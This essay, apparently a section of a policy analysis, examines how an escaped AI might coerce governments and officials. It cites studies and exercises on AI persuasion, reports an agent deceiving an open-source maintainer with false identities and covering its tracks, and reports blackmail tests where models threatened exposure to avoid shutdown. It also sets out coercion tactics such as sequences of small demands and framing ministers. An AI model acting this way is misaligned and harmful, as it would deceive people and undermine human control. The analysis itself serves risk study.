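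Gangs also have a reason to keep their promises, because their business depends on new victims believing that payment works. Conti, for example, had attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected over $150 million by January 2022, according to an FBI estimate quoted by SecurityWeek. ALPHV cheated its associate when it was closing down and no longer needed a good reputation. An AI that needs only one large concession is in roughly the same position.

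A demand for lasting power also threatens leaders' positions more than a ransom does. Chaves refused a much smaller demand, and the public suffered considerably as a result, so a president facing the AI might well hold out longer than he did.

The chief executive of the data centre may be easier to coerce. Within a day, Blount made a decision that affected fuel supplies across much of the country. An AI that threatened to wreck a data centre company's business might likewise get the chief executive to hand over servers before the cabinet had met. Most bans on ransom payments would not prevent this, because they cover only public bodies or only transfers of money. Florida's ban, which includes the words "otherwise comply", could cover a demand for servers, but only if the victim were a public body. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, so its ban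 might cover the companies that run them, but a ban on payments may not stop them from handing over computing power.

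## What AI systems have shown they can do to particular people and groups

Colonial Pipeline's chief executive paid a ransom within a day, so an AI might need to influence only one well-placed person rather than a whole cabinet. It would have to identify that person, persuade or threaten them, and direct harm or relief at particular people. There is strong evidence on AI persuasion, some on deception and threats, and very little on identifying the right person or targeting harm and relief.

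### Persuading strangers by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, supported the research and employs several of the researchers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the AI raised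 it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
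| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, spent studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner had made things up. A cabinet might therefore protect itself fairly easily by accepting only short messages from an AI and having someone check them before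 ministers reply.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Fading would matter little if an AI needed a minister to sign something irreversible that evening, but much more if it needed the cabinet to keep to a deal all winter.

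### From a survey participant to a general

A general who helps a hostile AI risks prison or death, far more than a participant risks by changing a rating or giving away a few pence. The participants had also agreed to take part and had no reason to think their partner was an enemy. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently when the stakes are higher or in conversations they would not have chosen to join. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and a general knows a great deal about the army.

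These are good reasons not to treat the study as a measure of how easily an AI could recruit an official. But an AI might not need any particular general. If it privately approached 50 officials, each with an independent 2 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is 64 percent. The AI could also ask for much less than treason. Milošević's associates never deserted him, but they lobbied for a settlement, and a minister who privately thought the search for the AI was hopeless could do the same.

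The same arithmetic also raises the AI's risk of being caught. If each of the 50 officials has a 10 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. An AI that approaches many people will almost certainly be found out, unless most of them have something to hide.

The AI might still achieve its purpose if it were found out. In Wong and colleagues' model, a ruler who doubts his allies takes power away from them. A president who learned that an AI had contacted 50 officials, but had heard from only five of them, might start to suspect the other 45.

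### Deceiving and threatening people

In July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate people outside a laboratory. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

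In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several false identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

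Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It seems to have done so to solve the challenge it had been given. For a government under coercion, the false identities may be the most worrying part, because a minister who hears the same advice from four apparently unconnected people may mistake it for a consensus.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and some runs contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI itself, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans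 an independent review.

The agent used persuasion and deceit, not threats. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would make threats, using models that are now well out of date. In one test, a model had access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80 percent or more. The researchers had written the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid shutdown. Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models almost never resorted to blackmail in tests of this kind, though they were also more likely to identify the scenarios as tests.

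In both years, the main finding was about what the models would do. The blackmail tests used a fictional executive, so they could not measure whether a threat works on a person. The maintainer was real, but one refusal is not enough to estimate how often others would refuse. The maintainer also had very little to lose by saying no, unlike an official whose secret an AI had discovered.

### Finding the right people and giving them power

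The agent in AISI's test found the people who could approve its code, but such people are usually fairly easy to identify in a software project. It is often harder to tell who holds power in a government. Someone who looked only at job titles in Cuba would choose President Díaz-Canel and might miss Raúl Castro, who is formally retired. To split a ruling group, an AI would also need to know who resented whom, and much of that is never written down.

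An AI may be able to imitate a government without having this knowledge. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a research institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés played against an AI that took the part of Russia. The attachés and outside experts then judged whether its behaviour was plausible. This tested how well the AI could imitate a state's strategy, but not whether it could identify which official in Moscow was ready to break with the others.

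Restoring power to chosen people would be harder still. Even a grid's own operators usually switch whole circuits, so an AI trying to reward one minister might have to reconnect a thousand neighbours too. People would also see the reward, and a secret offer is much less useful if the minister's district is the only one with its lights on. However, an AI could restore power to that district on purpose to make an honest minister look like a traitor.

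The AI would need lasting control of the switches to do any of this. A single break-in would not be enough, because engineers would try to shut it out. There is no public record of an AI cutting and restoring a real city's electricity district by district.

### Exercises in which people play the leaders

RAND, an American research organisation, has come closest to putting people in the president's position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

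The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

All four groups wanted to fight back. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted to work with China, which some had been ready to confront when they thought it might be behind the attack. They also wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the AI could reach it. A government that did this could black out its own people, so some of the public's hardship might come from the resistance itself.

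The players knew their emergency measures could do serious harm and asked for estimates of it. But only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would respond. They worried about panic and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Smith and colleagues describe the players as treating the public mainly as something to calm, protect or enlist. There is no sign that anyone asked how long people would be willing to keep suffering.

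The exercise does not show that real leaders would ignore the public. The AI in it had no known motives, made no demands and never communicated with the players, so they could not end the harm by conceding. The players also went home after two hours to houses with electricity. Some of them wanted to communicate with the AI, but said they would need to understand its motives first.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded an AI company, and criminals were using the company's model for cyberattacks. Acting against the company went against the leaders' own interests, because it meant admitting a failure and suffering political damage. This conflict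 of interest was one of the issues that dominated the discussions. A president who had championed an AI that later escaped would be in a similar position, although no AI had escaped in this scenario.

In some exercises, a person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing it in a group of about a dozen, with others playing roles such as president and chief of staff. A dice roll decided the AI's values, and his character put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Such a game can show how people react to an opponent that bargains and schemes, but not what a real AI could achieve. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be.

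None of these exercises tested whether protected leaders hold out longer. To test this, researchers could give several cabinets the same demand from an AI and randomly tell half of them that their own families had lost electricity. They could then give a sample of the public the same information and ask when they would concede. Players would still know that the blackout was imaginary, but a large difference between the two groups of cabinets would be better evidence than anything available now.

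Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI can turn serving officials against their government. No ethical experiment could give them as much to lose as a real crisis would.

### How an AI differs from a state or a gang

A state has a limited number of envoys, and Conti made a single appeal to all Costa Ricans. An AI could hold thousands of private conversations at the same time and make a different case in each. *Artificial Influence* (2023), which presents an argument but no experiment, adds that AI systems do not tire, can produce many possible replies and choose the most persuasive, and have no reputation to worry about. But a general has less reason to believe promises from an AI that has no reputation to lose and no record of keeping earlier ones.

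An AI might need to change only a few people's minds to win a public's support. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for a policy and can pay to shift opinion. Each further shift costs more than the last, so in the simplest version the elite raises support only to 50%, and only if the policy is worth the cost.

An AI coercing a country from outside could reason the same way. Suppose that shifting a share *x* of the public takes 1,000 × *x*² units of effort, and that a concession is worth 10 units to the AI. Raising support for conceding from 45 to 50 percent takes 2.5 units, so the AI would try. Raising it to 50 percent from 15 percent, about the share of Ukrainians who would accept any Russian demand, takes about 122. The AI would try that only if persuasion took less than a twelfth as much effort.

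Kunievsky also finds that an elite unsure which policy it will want next has a reason to keep the public close to evenly divided, because it can then tip the majority either way with little effort. An AI that expected to make more demands later might want a divided public for the same reason.

A blackout would make this kind of persuasion much harder, because the tenants' phones would soon run out of battery. People with generators would be the easiest to reach. An AI might therefore find it easier to talk to protected leaders than to the people suffering most, unless it restored enough power for those people to charge their phones.

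### Demands that threaten leaders and demands that don't

Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence might end up ruling states. A president who took this seriously would see an AI's demand for computing power as a threat to the presidency, and would have a strong reason to resist even if the public was desperate.

But the AI could start with a much smaller demand. In the opening section's first invented case, the president faced even odds and refused, because half of the 40 he would lose by conceding was more than the 5 he expected to lose by holding out. Suppose the AI instead makes five smaller demands, one after another, threatening a new blackout each time, and the president would lose 8 by granting each one. Half of 8 is 4, which is less than 5, so if he considers each demand separately, he grants all five and loses the same 40. If he saw the pattern at the start,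 he would count the later losses too and refuse the first demand.

Granting an AI's early demands might not look like surrender. The AI could ask an official to delay an inspection or leave one group of servers running, and the official might think agreeing was a sensible way to buy time. Members of the government would be more likely to recognise the pattern if they told one another what they had granted.

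Protected leaders might not resist an AI's coercion longer than the public wants. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* recounts a 2018 crisis exercise in which the American team kept an AI incident secret from the teams playing China, Russia and NATO until the final debrief. A cabinet that had granted an AI's small request could have similar reasons to keep it secret, and the public could not object to a concession it didn't know about.
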